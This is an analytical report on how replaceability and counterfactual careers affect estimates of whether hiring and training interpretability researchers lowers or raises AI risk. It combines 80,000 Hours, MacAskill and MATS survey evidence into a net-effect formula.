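# Counterfactual careers and replaceability in estimates of whether interpretability hiring helps or harms AI safety

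## What replaceability means and why it matters for interpretability hiring

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. Many of the people who fund and recruit them hope to make AI safer. It is hard to say whether hiring a particular person does so, because she would otherwise have done something else with her career, and somebody else might have done her work. The argument about how much to subtract from her impact for that second possibility is called replaceability.

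Suppose an interpretability team at an AI company hires a physicist in the last year of her PhD, and two of her friends disagree about whether this made AI safer. One thinks it obviously did, since one more capable person is now trying to understand these systems. The other is less sure, because if she had said no, the team would have hired the next person on its list, who would have done much of the same work. It matters a lot whether she would otherwise have stayed in physics or joined a team that trains larger models, and it also matters where the applicant who lost the post to her ends up working. The company can also use whatever the team learns about its models to build better ones. The friends could agree about her talent and the dangers of AI and still disagree about the hire, because most of their disagreement is about what would have happened without it.

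Capabilities research is work whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful or cheaper to build. Safety research is work meant to lower the risk of serious harm from AI systems, and people often count interpretability as part of it. The first definition depends on effect and the second on intention, so a single project can satisfy both. *Anonymous advice*, a set of expert opinions collected by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, notes that some safety work is intertwined with capabilities work, and that many of the jobs in which people learn enough to contribute to safety also advance capabilities. Field-building means recruiting, training and funding people so that more of them work in a research field. The sceptical friend's questions apply to each career a field-building programme changes, and changed careers are most of what such a programme produces.

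### The surgeon

The standard example comes from Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. A surgeon performs 100 life-saving operations and seems to have saved 100 lives. But if she had chosen another career, the hospital would probably have hired another surgeon, who would have performed many of the same operations. Her true impact, which Todd also calls her counterfactual impact, is the difference in outcomes between these two cases.

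In the podcast conversation *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Todd put numbers on the case. If the surgeon appears to save 100 lives but saves only 10 after accounting for the other surgeon, Todd divides 10 by 100 to get a "replaceability factor" of 10%. His interviewer, Arden Koehler, reasonably found this confusing, because a more replaceable surgeon has a lower factor. The topic page on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, has the same quirk because it defines replaceability as how much a role's impact would vary if the next candidate held it. The replacement share, the fraction of a post's output that would exist without this person, is easier to use, and for Todd's surgeon it is 0.9.

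The philosopher William MacAskill took the argument much further in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). He imagines Sophie, who can work as a doctor for a charity or take a lucrative job and give away two thirds of her pay. At the charity she might save ten lives a week, but the runner-up would have saved nine, so she adds one. Nobody else would have made her donations, which is an argument for earning to give, or choosing a job for the money and donating much of it. MacAskill then applied the same reasoning to jobs that do harm. If Sophie turns down a post at a petrochemical company, another engineer takes it and the company emits as much carbon dioxide as before. So she makes no one worse off by accepting, and her donations make other people better off. 80,000 Hours argued along similar lines in its early years. In *The replaceability effect*, one of its first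 posts on the subject, it assumed for the sake of argument that banking is harmful and asked whether it is therefore bad to become a banker.

Comparing Sophie with a single runner-up ignores what the runner-up does instead. That surgeon now works at a different hospital, perhaps in a post that a third surgeon wanted. In his thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) called the two-person comparison the Simple Analysis and criticised it on these grounds. Each hire sets off a series of replacements, or displacement chain, and a proper account has to add up the effects at every step. Counting the whole chain only refines the estimate for the surgeon, but it could determine whether hiring the physicist helps or harms safety, since the chain may run from a safety team into a capabilities team.

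### What Todd took back in 2015

By 2015 Todd had come to think that people were relying far too much on the replaceability argument. In 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, he described two misuses. One is to ignore direct harm. For example, a person considering a job that some people think harmful, such as one in part of the financial sector, might reason that the harm doesn't count because someone else would do it anyway. The other is to ignore direct impact. A person considering a job at an excellent non-profit might see little point in taking it because the non-profit would otherwise hire someone else.

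The physicist could easily make either mistake. She makes the first if she joins a capabilities team on the grounds that it has plenty of applicants, and the second if she stays in physics just because many people have applied for the interpretability post.

Todd objected to both because the surgeon example shows that true impact is smaller than direct impact, but not by how much. If the right correction is one half, a job that does a great deal of good or harm still does a lot of it after the correction. He gave three reasons why the correction may be modest.

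If the employer can't find anyone else at the salary on offer, the post stays empty and the replacement share is zero. Ben Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, describes firms where this is normal. They hire every qualified person they can find, so one more hire doesn't take a job from anyone else.

The substitute may also be worse. Employers make offers to the candidate they rank highest, and Todd reports that organisations often say they find hiring very hard, which suggests a sizeable gap between the top candidate and the next. In the conversation with Koehler, he said it "wouldn't be crazy" for the top candidate to have twice the impact of the marginal one, in which case replaceability would remove at most half of the top candidate's impact. Such a gap is possible even with several hundred applicants, because if ability has a long upper tail, the best two can be further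 apart in ability than two people in the middle.

Finally, the person who would have taken the job is free to do something else, and if they also want to do good, the good they do elsewhere counts too. Todd later noticed that this reason and the empty-post reason offset each other. If the surgeon is fully replaceable, a whole extra surgeon becomes available for other work. If she isn't replaceable at all, all of her own work counts, so some good gets added either way. Koehler replied that the freed person needs somewhere useful to go, and there may be nowhere if good posts are scarce. Todd agreed that such a shortage would make people more replaceable.

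None of this is based on measurement. The 2015 article contains no hiring data, and the remark about how hard organisations find recruitment comes from unnamed employers. In 2020 Todd guessed that supply and demand in the labour market would call for a correction of 0.5 on average, which Koehler said sounded "suspiciously convenient". But the reasons do show that nobody can assume a replacement share near 1 just because a job is competitive.

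Todd added that most ethical theories that judge actions by more than their consequences hold that it is wrong to harm someone even if another person would have harmed them anyway. For example, it is wrong to shoot a man even if a hitman would have shot him a moment later. There are also consequentialist reasons to avoid harmful work, which can damage a person's character and reputation and encourage others to do the same. MacAskill had already ruled out careers such as contract killing and defended less extreme jobs in oil, arms and finance. Todd's example makes that distinction harder to defend. But a reader who cares only about the total effect on AI risk can disregard the example, because whether the shooting is wrong doesn't affect how many people die.

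Todd still thought that direct and true impact differ, and that advice which looks only at direct impact is shallow. He also kept the argument that donations from earning to give would very likely not have happened otherwise, because so few people donate 30% or more of their income, though he now thought this argument fairly weak. In the rest of the article, he apologised that 80,000 Hours had at times presented a misleadingly simple picture in which a person's direct impact is typically near zero, had used it as a partial defence of harmful jobs, and had been slow to correct the record when it saw people misusing the idea. He worried that some readers had been too discouraged to take jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours.

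He advised either researching the particular case, for instance by asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you, or relying on more reliable considerations, such as personal fit, the quality of the organisation's work, and career capital (the skills, contacts and credentials you gain from a job).

That is sensible advice for one person choosing between jobs that all do some good. Halving a positive impact leaves it positive, and Todd's point in 2020 was that other uncertainties are usually far bigger than a factor of two. The advice applies less well to interpretability hiring, which can do both good and harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the physicist's safety work is worth ten units and half of it would have existed without her, which leaves five. The applicant she displaced joins a capabilities team and does six units of harm there that nobody else would have done.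 The net effect of the hire is minus one, but without the halving it would appear to be plus four. Todd's third reason is also not reassuring here, because he assumed that the displaced applicant would go to another socially useful organisation, and in this example that applicant does the harm.

### Why interpretability is a hard case

Knowing how a neural network works can help make AI safer, but it can also help make AI more capable. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) counts a network as understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals with it. The goals it lists include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition, editing a model's internals to change what it does, and improving how models train and run. The paper mentions image models that identify fish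 partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. An engineer who discovers this learns not to trust the model on photos of fish with no fingers in view, and also learns what to fix in order to sell a better model. One contributor to *Anonymous advice* names interpretability among the areas that plausibly advance safety and capabilities together. How often it has actually helped capabilities is disputed, but because it might, one more interpretability researcher can't be counted as a pure gain for safety.

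### The assumption that faster progress is harmful

All the harms in the physicist's story depend on the premise that faster capabilities progress raises the risk of serious harm from AI. Without that premise, it isn't a harm if a displaced applicant goes to train larger models.

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, revised 2024) makes the basic case for the premise, which is that the leading companies are trying to build very powerful general systems, competition pushes them to hurry, and each advance leaves everyone less time to reduce the dangers. A contributor to *Anonymous advice* gives an example. Suppose humanity has five years between the invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) and someone using it to destroy everything. Suppose also that some safety problem takes twenty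 years to solve without an AGI to study and ten years with one. If progress is steady, the five years after AGI are enough to solve half the problem, and the other half needs ten years of work beforehand. Any hire that brings AGI forward leaves less time for that earlier work.

80,000 Hours gives two caveats. The world's supply of computing power may keep growing whether or not researchers make progress, so a slowdown now could lead to a sharper jump later (a problem known as hardware overhang), leaving less time to study models that resemble dangerous ones but aren't yet dangerous. An unusually responsible company might also do good by staying ahead of careless rivals, though 80,000 Hours notes that this argument requires believing such a company exists.

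The experts 80,000 Hours consulted also disagreed. It approached 22 people for *Anonymous advice* and printed the 11 answers it received. Some call capabilities work close to indefensible. One thinks speeding up capabilities is bad, all else equal, but that a single engineer's contribution is usually small and easily outweighed. Another doubts that shortening timelines reduces safety much, and points out that one more author at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, would have joined about 6,000 others in 2021. Yet another lists considerations on both sides, including that a shorter timeline may leave fewer organisations building AGI at the critical moment, and advises against confidence in any answer. We can't tell from the answers how common each opinion is, because 80,000 Hours chose these people partly for their range of views and half of them didn't reply. The answers are also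 several years old. Still, they make it hard to treat the premise as settled among people who worry about AI risk.

The physicist's two friends therefore need to check whether they share this assumption, because people who reject it will score every later term differently. Someone who thinks acceleration is harmless can score every capabilities effect as zero, so hiring the physicist could be useful or a waste of money, but not dangerous. Someone who fears a hardware overhang more than a fast start might count hiring her as a loss if she would otherwise have trained larger models. Someone who trusts one company more than its rivals would score the same discovery as good if that company had it and bad if a competitor did.

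## The terms in an estimate of one hire's net effect

Suppose the physicist's two friends agree that faster capabilities progress is harmful. To judge the hire, they still have to compare her actual career with the one she would otherwise have had, allowing for replaceability in both. Most writers on replaceability have argued about these factors one at a time. The formula below is this report's own way of combining them.

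### From two careers to a formula

The physicist's interpretability work makes AI safer by some amount, and through its spillover into capabilities it also makes AI more dangerous by some amount. The work is worth the difference. If the team had hired the runner-up, part of the same work would exist anyway, spillover included, so replaceability shrinks the good and the harm together. (If the spillover were larger than the safety value, it would be good news that she was easy to replace, because the hire would then have done little damage.)

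She may also leave. Any years she later spends training larger models count as capabilities research, and they do harm to the extent that nobody else would have done the same work.

The friends then have to subtract the effect of what she would have done otherwise. If she would have trained larger models, the hire prevented some harm, but again only the harm that nobody else would have done in her place. If she would have joined another safety team, that team loses whatever part of her contribution it can't get from someone else. If she would have stayed in physics, her alternative has no effect on AI risk and counts as zero.

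To add these up, the friends need a common unit. A convenient one is the harm done by one extra career of typical capabilities research, where "extra" means the work would not otherwise exist. Three such careers would cancel out an interpretability career with a safety value of 3.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | safety value of a full interpretability career |
| k | spillover of that career into capabilities |
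| t | value of a full career in other safety research |
| p_C, p_S, p_O | chances that the recruit would otherwise have done capabilities research, other safety research, or something outside AI (they sum to 1) |
| a, b, c | replacement shares for the interpretability post, another safety post and a capabilities role |
| e | later exit: the share of the recruit's subsequent career spent on capabilities research |

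The net effect of the hire is then

(1 − e)(1 − a)(s − k) + (p_C − e)(1 − c) − p_S(1 − b)t

and a positive result means that the hire lowers the risk from AI.

The middle term combines the harm the hire prevents, p_C(1 − c), with the harm the recruit does after leaving, e(1 − c). Here p_C is a probability and e is a share of a career, but in expectation a 30% chance of a whole capabilities career equals spending 30% of a career there for certain. For the same reason, p_C should include any capabilities years the recruit would have drifted into after starting somewhere else. Otherwise we would blame the hire for exits that would have happened anyway.

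The chance of a career outside AI, p_O, doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects the estimate because a higher p_O lowers the other two probabilities. If the physicist would certainly have stayed in physics, hiring her takes nothing from other safety teams and prevents no capabilities research. If she later goes to train larger models, nothing offsets the harm.

The formula is greatly simplified. It treats a year of work in 2026 as equal to one in 2040, assumes the recruit would be about as productive in capabilities research as a typical researcher, and leaves out people who leave interpretability for harmless work.

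Some published estimates are narrower. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* uses the Center for AI Safety's models to value several student programmes in "quality-adjusted research years", and counts only benefits for technical safety research. It leaves out spillover, capabilities careers prevented and later exit, so it can't show whether a programme does harm by supplying capabilities teams with staff. The estimate might still be fine for ranking programmes that everyone already believes to be good.

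Employers can easily forget the lost safety work, p_S(1 − b)t. *Altruistic organizations should consider counterfactuals*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that hiring a candidate who would do X good at an organisation and Y good elsewhere adds only X − Y, so the organisation should instead hire a less altruistic candidate who would do more than X − Y good there and little elsewhere. The post gives the example of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, which hires some researchers who would otherwise have worked on relatively unimportant mathematics in academia. According to the post, the argument is likely to change very few hiring decisions.

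An interpretability team that followed this advice would favour candidates who would otherwise work on capabilities, since hiring them takes no one away from safety research and may prevent some harm. But someone who was willing to train larger models at 25 may well still be willing at 30, so the candidates with the highest p_C probably have a high e as well. A commenter on the post also worried that an employee with little interest in the mission might not point out a consideration that makes three months of their own work irrelevant. That would lower s in the formula.

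### Credit and blame for capabilities careers

Suppose the director of an interpretability training programme tells a funder that the programme has kept talented people away from capabilities teams. The funder replies that several graduates now work on those teams. The director answers that this makes no difference, because the companies that hired them had many applicants and would have hired somebody else.

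The director can't use replaceability to excuse sending some graduates into capabilities research and still claim full credit for keeping others out. If the companies would have hired somebody else, they also did so when her other graduates turned them down, so keeping those graduates away achieved very little. The same factor, (1 − c), scales both the credit and the blame. The two misuses of replaceability that 80,000 Hours described in 2015 have a similar symmetry, but it is stricter in the director's case because the credit and the blame come from the same kind of job at the same companies.

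People who disagree about c therefore disagree only about how much the capabilities term matters. If c is close to 1, the term is close to zero and the result depends on the two kinds of safety work. If c is small, the term could be the largest in the formula. As long as c is below 1, the term's sign depends only on whether recruits would have spent more of their careers on capabilities without the hire than with it.

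The director could escape if the two groups of people differ. Write c₀ for the replacement share of someone who goes straight into capabilities research and c₁ for someone who gets there after working on interpretability. The capabilities term becomes

p_C(1 − c₀) − e(1 − c₁)

and she needs c₁ to be the larger of the two.

A year of capabilities work would probably do more harm after the programme than before it, which makes c₁ lower than c₀. A physicist who has spent four years studying the insides of large models is more useful to a company that trains them, and harder to replace with someone equally good. This difference grows with the amount the programme teaches her.

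Differences in motive are a more promising reason to think that taking the job reduces harm. MacAskill suggests that Sophie, his altruistic engineer, might cause a petrochemical company to emit less carbon dioxide than a typical engineer would, because she cares about emissions and they don't. He also discusses Bernard Williams's case of George, who is offered a job making chemical weapons that would otherwise go to someone who would pursue the work with far more zeal. In cases like these the replacement would do more harm, so c is above 1. The director might hope that her graduates would likewise do less harm on capabilities teams than the people who would otherwise be hired.

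But someone who cares about the harm reduces it only if she also does the job differently. MacAskill's example is Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran his munitions factories less efficiently than another manager would have. A researcher on a capabilities team who tried this would be deceiving her employer and might soon lose her job. Trying to influence what the company builds is more respectable, but the case for it rests on evidence that people in her position have such influence. MacAskill also concedes that people in lucrative jobs may lose their ideals through contact with colleagues who don't share them. And when graduates leave safety work for capabilities work, the move may itself be evidence that they care less about the harm.

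Even if safety-minded people make capabilities teams less harmful, this may not help the director's defence much. Many of her recruits presumably cared about safety before they applied. If such people do good on capabilities teams, she has been taking them away from places where they would have done good, and c₀ is above 1 too. Her defence works best if the recruits began to care about safety during the programme and still cared after they left.

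### The people further down the chain

The formula counts the work that replacements would do in the physicist's posts but leaves out what they do when they don't get those posts. Todd's thesis uses the term "Sophisticated Analysis" for an accounting that follows the whole chain of displacement.

Following just one more move is manageable. Take the next person in line for a post, and let V be the value of what they would do without it, in the same unit as before. If they would do other safety research with chance q_S and capabilities research with chance q_C, then

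V = q_S(1 − b)t − q_C(1 − c)

V is positive for someone who would mostly do safety research, negative for someone who would mostly do capabilities research, and zero for someone who would leave AI. It will differ between posts, so write V_I for the next person in line for the interpretability post, V_S for the other safety post and V_C for the capabilities role. The extra terms are

(1 − e) a V_I − p_S b V_S − (p_C − e) c V_C

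Hiring the physicist frees the interpretability runner-up to do other work, worth V_I. If the physicist would otherwise have joined another safety team, that team fills its vacancy with someone who gives up work worth V_S. If she would otherwise have joined the capabilities company, the company fills its vacancy with someone who gives up work worth V_C. If that person comes from another capabilities team, that team loses a researcher, so V_C is negative and subtracting it gives a gain. If the person comes from safety research, the company takes a researcher away from safety.

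These terms treat the replacement shares as the chances that somebody else would have filled each post, which is right only if the replacement would be as good as the recruit. If the runner-up would certainly have taken the interpretability post but done half as much in it, a is 0.5, but the physicist has displaced a whole person, so V_I should count in full.

*Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, another EA Forum post, describes a best-case chain of hires. You take a software job at Charity A, and the next-best candidate takes a job at Charity B that would have gone to a less skilled developer. That developer goes to Charity C and replaces someone who wasn't really qualified. All three charities end up with better software, even though you were only slightly better than the runner-up. The post limits the argument to jobs where the other applicants share your values,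 which excludes careers such as party politics, where they might not.

Interpretability may be closer to politics than to charity software. Suppose the runner-up would have done the job exactly as well as the physicist, so that a is 1. Her interpretability work then adds nothing, and on that side of the comparison the hire adds only whatever the runner-up does next, which he will choose according to his priorities, not hers. Perhaps he also wants to prevent a catastrophe and joins another safety team. But perhaps he enjoys finding out how neural networks work and would be just as happy using what he finds to make them faster. In that case, although the physicist wanted to reduce the risk from AI, the main effect of her taking the job may be that he joins a capabilities team.

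The problem tends to get worse further along the chain of job moves. Applicants for a safety post are more worried about AI than most machine-learning researchers, but the people they displace elsewhere are probably less worried than the applicants, and after a few moves we should expect something close to the average researcher's priorities. In most charity work, this only means that later moves do less of the good you care about, but here they can do harm. Someone with unusual priorities therefore has a reason to prefer a post that would otherwise stay empty, because most of the effect then comes from her own work.

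The chain also explains why people who agree about a hire can give very different figures for its impact. Suppose that without the physicist, three people would hold three equally important interpretability posts and produce 9, 7 and 3 units of useful work a year. She would produce 10. Her impact is 10 if we count only her own output, or 1 if we compare her with the runner-up. But if the team hires her and everyone else moves down one post, only the weakest researcher loses a job, and the field's total output rises from 19 to 26, which makes her impact on the field 7.

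We get the same 7 by comparing her directly with the weakest person who would have had a post. The gains along the chain are 10 − 9, 9 − 7 and 7 − 3, which add up to 10 − 3 because the middle terms cancel. This shortcut is useful because people often have some idea of what a barely employable researcher in their field can do, but rarely know who came second for a particular job. Baseball statisticians similarly compare a player with a substitute any team could easily find.

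The shortcut works only if the posts are equally valuable and vacancies pass down the line without long gaps. It also requires deciding whether the physicist's line is interpretability, safety research or machine learning as a whole. And it assumes that the last person displaced does nothing that matters. If the researcher who produced 3 units leaves to train larger models, the comparison with him gives the wrong answer, and so do the other two counts. They leave out the harm he does, which is included only in the total difference between the world with the hire and the world without it. Nobody can observe the world without the hire, so the best we can do is follow the chain for a step or two and guess at the rest.

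### Why a programme is not a sum of hires

It is tempting to estimate the effect of one hire and multiply by 500 to get the effect of a programme that trains 500 people. For small changes there is something to be said for this. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* asks how many extra jobs come into being when one more person enters a labour market. In the textbook model, the newcomer lowers wages very slightly, so employers create some jobs and some other workers leave for different fields. The number of extra jobs is

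D / (D + S)

where D measures how strongly employers' hiring responds to wages and S how strongly the supply of workers does. If the two are equal, one entrant adds half a job. If all the workers are equally good, the rest of the entrant's contribution would have existed anyway, and the replacement share is S / (D + S).

If 1,000 newcomers to a job market would have an effect, each has a thousandth of it on average, because one more applicant usually changes no employer's plans but occasionally makes an employer reconsider. For example, if an entrant lowers the going wage from $15.01 to $15.00, and there is an even chance that this gets one more person hired, the entrant has added half a job in expectation.

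Values for D and S are hard to find. 80,000 Hours cites two studies of how readily nurses respond to pay at an individual hospital. One estimated the elasticity at between 1.3 and 3.8, and the other estimated it at 0.1. In a comment under Kuhn's post, Todd suggested that one entrant typically adds between 0.2 and 0.8 jobs, but he gave no data for the range.

Averaging works as long as the market stays roughly the same, but a large programme may change it. If the programme raises pay, it draws people from capabilities teams and other safety teams, whose alternatives may be very different from those of the physicist who would have come anyway. That would change p_C and p_S. If it makes interpretability prestigious, it may attract ambitious students who care more about prestige than safety and will leave when another field becomes fashionable, which would change e. If it creates new posts, the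 first people to fill them displace nobody, and some runners-up who would have gone to capabilities teams get safety jobs instead, which would change a. A figure calculated with the old values would then no longer apply.

A programme that trains people without creating posts has the opposite problem. 80,000 Hours points out that an extra applicant adds no places when the number of places is fixed, as it is in British medical schools. If interpretability teams have fixed budgets, 500 newly trained applicants mostly add competition for the same jobs. The replacement share rises towards 1, and the programme's main effect depends on where the applicants who aren't hired go instead.

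If a student gives up a place at medical school, someone else takes it and the number of doctors doesn't change, but a qualified doctor who quits does reduce the number, at least to some extent. A fellowship for future interpretability researchers may work the same way, so it would be a mistake to use the ease of filling a fellowship place to estimate how easily the field could replace a researcher who leaves five years later.

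Kuhn described firms that hire everyone who is good enough, where a new hire seems to displace nobody. Paul, a commenter on Kuhn's post, doubted this because someone has to decide what counts as good enough, and he expected the bar to rise slowly as people enter the sector and fall as they leave. One extra researcher might then displace no identifiable person, but 500 would raise the bar and keep out weaker applicants. In the same thread, Todd noted that the thousandth doctor achieves less than the tenth. If interpretability research is similar, s falls as the programme grows.

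Averages can mislead even when the market doesn't change. If the researchers who are hardest to replace in interpretability are also the ones capabilities teams most want to hire away, then multiplying the average of (1 − e) by the average of (1 − a) overstates what the programme achieves. It is safer to calculate the effect for each recruit, or at least for each group of similar recruits, and then add up the results.

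But adding up the recruits' individual contributions can also badly understate a programme's contribution. Suppose the same programme trained both the physicist and the runner-up. Each looks fully replaceable, because if either had turned the post down, the other would have taken it. By that reckoning, neither contributed anything to the team's work, so the programme's contribution is zero. Yet without the programme, neither would have applied, and the post might have stayed empty.

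## What recruited researchers would otherwise have done

If the physicist had turned down the interpretability job, she might have gone to train larger models, joined another safety team, or stayed in physics. These alternatives have probabilities p_C, p_S and p_O, as defined in the previous section. Nobody has measured them for people who go into interpretability. The nearest evidence comes from AI safety training programmes, which have asked their participants what they would otherwise have done.

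### Capabilities research and other jobs in AI

By 2023 some people in AI safety worried that training programmes were bringing talented people into AI who would end up advancing capabilities. MATS, a programme in which senior safety researchers mentor newcomers for a few months, replied that most of its scholars would have worked in AI or machine learning anyway. Its median scholar was a master's or PhD student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% of scholars were undergraduates. Mentors generally picked people already involved in AI.

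This inference is reasonable for someone three years into a machine learning PhD. It is weaker for our physicist, whose degree is evidence that she can do hard technical work but not that she was heading for AI. "AI or machine learning" also covers much more than capabilities research, including work on safety teams and at hospitals that use image classifiers. So even if MATS is right about most of its scholars, p_C could be well below one half.

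MATS also described how it discourages people who aren't serious about safety. It advertised mainly by word of mouth and through AI safety forums and job boards, asked applicants difficult questions about AI safety, expected them to know the material of an introductory course, and offered much less money than an industry internship. These barriers probably select people who care about the risk, but someone who reads the forums, has taken the course and will accept the lower pay is also more likely than most machine-learning students to find a way into safety research without MATS. The barriers also deter people who would certainly have gone to train larger models, so the better they work, the less credit MATS can take for keeping people out of capabilities research.

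At the start of its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked its 63 scholars what they would most likely have been doing that winter if MATS didn't exist. The most common answer, at 24%, was alignment research without a mentor. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and MATS uses the term loosely for technical safety work.) Another 21% said they would have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment, 13% would have done alignment research with a mentor, and 13% would have taken classes.

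The 21% is the closest published figure to p_C, but it is a poor estimate. The true p_C could be lower, because someone who would otherwise have maintained payroll software gives the same answer as someone who would have made a large model cheaper to train. One scholar expected to have become a research engineer at an AI lab, but added that this may not have been realistic. The true p_C could also be higher, because MATS asked about one winter and the formula covers a whole career. A student who would have spent the winter in classes might well have joined a capabilities team after graduating.

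Established academics are a different case because they will publish something whatever happens. If a professor would otherwise have written papers on making models more capable, it seems better for her to write about how models work, and her students may follow her. But she would probably choose her new topics for the same reasons as her old ones, because they are interesting or because her colleagues will admire them, and many such topics are also useful for capabilities. For her, p_C is close to 1 but the spillover k is probably high. If her old papers had little influence on the companies that train the largest models, moving her to interpretability also prevents less harm than the formula assumes for a typical capabilities career.

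A recruiter who persuades a machine-learning professor to take up interpretability in 2026 should also allow for a fair chance that she would have done so anyway. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of the papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, according to a language model's classification of titles and abstracts. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had some connection with a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The 2026 count misses some connections, but most of the growth seems to come from researchers whom the safety community didn't recruit.

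### Other safety work

If each of the 63 scholars gave a single answer, 37% said they would have spent the winter on alignment research without MATS. They were asked to pick one category, but according to MATS's summary they could give several, in which case the share is lower. Most of this group expected a worse version of the same thing. One would have done similar research with less mentorship, and another named the Astra Fellowship, a research programme running in Berkeley at the same time. Seven of the eight who would have had a mentor anyway were students.

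Suppose the physicist is one of them and would otherwise have studied neural networks at another organisation. The formula counts this as other safety research, with a value t equal to s − k because it is the same kind of work. If the two posts are equally hard to fill, the gain and the loss cancel, and the only net benefit of hiring her is whatever she does better in the new place. That may still justify hiring her, since a good mentor could easily double what a first-year researcher gets done.

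The more worrying possibility is that she would have done something more useful. Some safety researchers have argued since 2023 that interpretability draws too many newcomers away from work such as technical support for AI regulation, testing models with hostile inputs, and monitoring the reasoning that models write out. They pointed out that 14 of the 16 final projects were on interpretability in a June 2023 course run by ARENA, which teaches the engineering skills that safety research requires. Apart Research, which organises weekend research competitions, drew about three times as many people to its interpretability events as to its other technical ones. The interpretability places at MATS were among the most competitive, and some rejected applicants were discouraged.

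If these critics are right about the alternatives, a hire can do harm even if nobody joins a capabilities team. Suppose an interpretability career is worth 2 after subtracting spillover, another safety career is worth 3, and half of the work in either post would get done without this person. Moving them from the other safety career to interpretability then gains 1 and loses 1.5.

The ARENA figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork, and participants chose interpretability partly because they had spent the course around people who did it. An interest formed over four weeks may not lead to a career. By the end, some participants' opinion of interpretability had risen and others' had fallen, while their opinion of technical safety research in general had improved more consistently.

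Defenders of interpretability also argue that nobody can list the uses of a scientific breakthrough in advance. Astronomers couldn't have justified their work to Galileo's contemporaries by its applications, and a real understanding of how neural networks function might likewise make new kinds of safety work possible. This is a decent argument for having an interpretability field, but it doesn't settle whether the next newcomer should join it. Even people who make the argument have conceded that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability. Methods have improved since then, which raises s, but that doesn't settle how many people the field needs either.

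One reply to the critics is that interpretability may be almost the only safety research a beginner can do productively. Small models are free to download, the problems are self-contained, and a student with a laptop can find something new. If that is right, a newcomer who couldn't do interpretability would have gone back to whatever she was doing before, not into AI regulation. The critics grant that interpretability is unusually good at attracting technical people to safety, and they use it in their own teaching, but they object that people don't move on from it. Interpretability's popularity in the project counts is consistent with a high p_S, if it diverts people who were coming into safety anyway, or a low p_S, if it brings in people who wouldn't have come.

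It is hard to say whether interpretability still dominates, because the available figures measure different things. In the summer of 2023, about a fifth of final projects at MATS were on mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to work out the algorithms inside a network, while a third involved evaluating models or demonstrating dangerous behaviour. The following winter, 52% of MATS presentations featured interpretability of some kind. MATS concluded that this share was too high. It had about 60 scholars in a field it estimated at roughly 500 technical researchers, and it worried about accidentally steering the whole field. The next cohort had about 90 scholars and 40 mentors, at least four of whom worked on governance.

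The conference data are the best guide for later years. Interpretability accounts for 657 of the 2,328 safety papers accepted between 2019 and 2026, or 28%, making it the largest of 17 topics. AI control, which looks for ways to get useful work from models that may be untrustworthy, accounts for nine papers. These counts leave out blog posts, preprints and workshop papers, where a lot of safety research appears, so they exaggerate how neglected some topics are. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety, up from 300 in 2022, so hiring a given number of people for interpretability now takes a smaller share of those available for other safety work.

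Training a recruit also takes time away from her mentor's safety work, a loss that an estimate based only on her own career would miss. When MATS surveyed its mentors, 74% said that mentoring had taken time from their projects outside the programme, and 95% said that another scholar would have slowed their own work. These mentors are senior safety researchers, and MATS regards their time as its scarcest resource. If a mentor gives up a month of good research to train someone who would have become a safety researcher anyway, the programme may have reduced the amount of safety research done that year. However, the mentor gets some research assistance in return, and the scholar may later make up for the lost month many times over.

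### Work outside AI

There is hardly any evidence about what interpretability recruits from fields such as physics would otherwise have done. No programme publishes figures on how many of its interpretability recruits would have remained physicists, mathematicians or neuroscientists. MATS lists mathematics, physics and neuroscience among the backgrounds it looks for. It claims that most of its scholars would have worked in AI anyway, but doesn't distinguish scholars with these backgrounds from computer scientists.

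A few individual answers suggest the range. One scholar told MATS that their alternative was a regular software development job. In a later survey, one alum told MATS that they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research at all without the programme, and that they were less than 70% sure this change was for the better. Another had temporarily left a PhD to do something unrelated, which slightly strained their relationship with their supervisor. Someone else had become a postdoctoral researcher on other topics and thought about alignment in their spare time, so recruitment had changed what they did outside work more than it had changed their career.

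Interpretability may draw more people from outside AI than other safety topics do, because it resembles natural science and lets people with mathematical training use what they already know. A physicist with no interest in drafting regulations might enjoy finding out how a network does arithmetic. If so, p_O is higher for interpretability than for safety work as a whole, and the critics' worry about other safety work is less serious.

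But p_O for physicists depends on the job market and on how many years the estimate covers. Many physicists leave academia for technical jobs in industry, and in 2026 a lot of those jobs involve AI. The physicist who says she would have stayed in physics may be right about the next two years but not the next ten. If she would have ended up at an AI company by 2030 anyway, recruitment didn't cause all the capabilities work she does later.

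### What the training programmes have measured

Funders have put at least $70 million into AI safety talent programmes, but the programmes have published surprisingly little about what would have happened without them. As of 2026, none of 17 prominent programmes, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot Impact and AI Safety Camp, had published a comparison of its participants with anyone else. None had followed up its rejected applicants or admitted people by lottery. Only two reported a response rate for the survey behind their claims about outcomes, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort began.

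Some of this is understandable, because the programmes are young, most last less than six months, and their staff think time is short. Coefficient Giving, one of the field's largest funders, has reportedly investigated MATS in detail without publishing its findings. ML4Good, which runs short safety bootcamps and wasn't among the 17, has published an assessment that includes a response rate and full costs, and it plans to add a comparison group.

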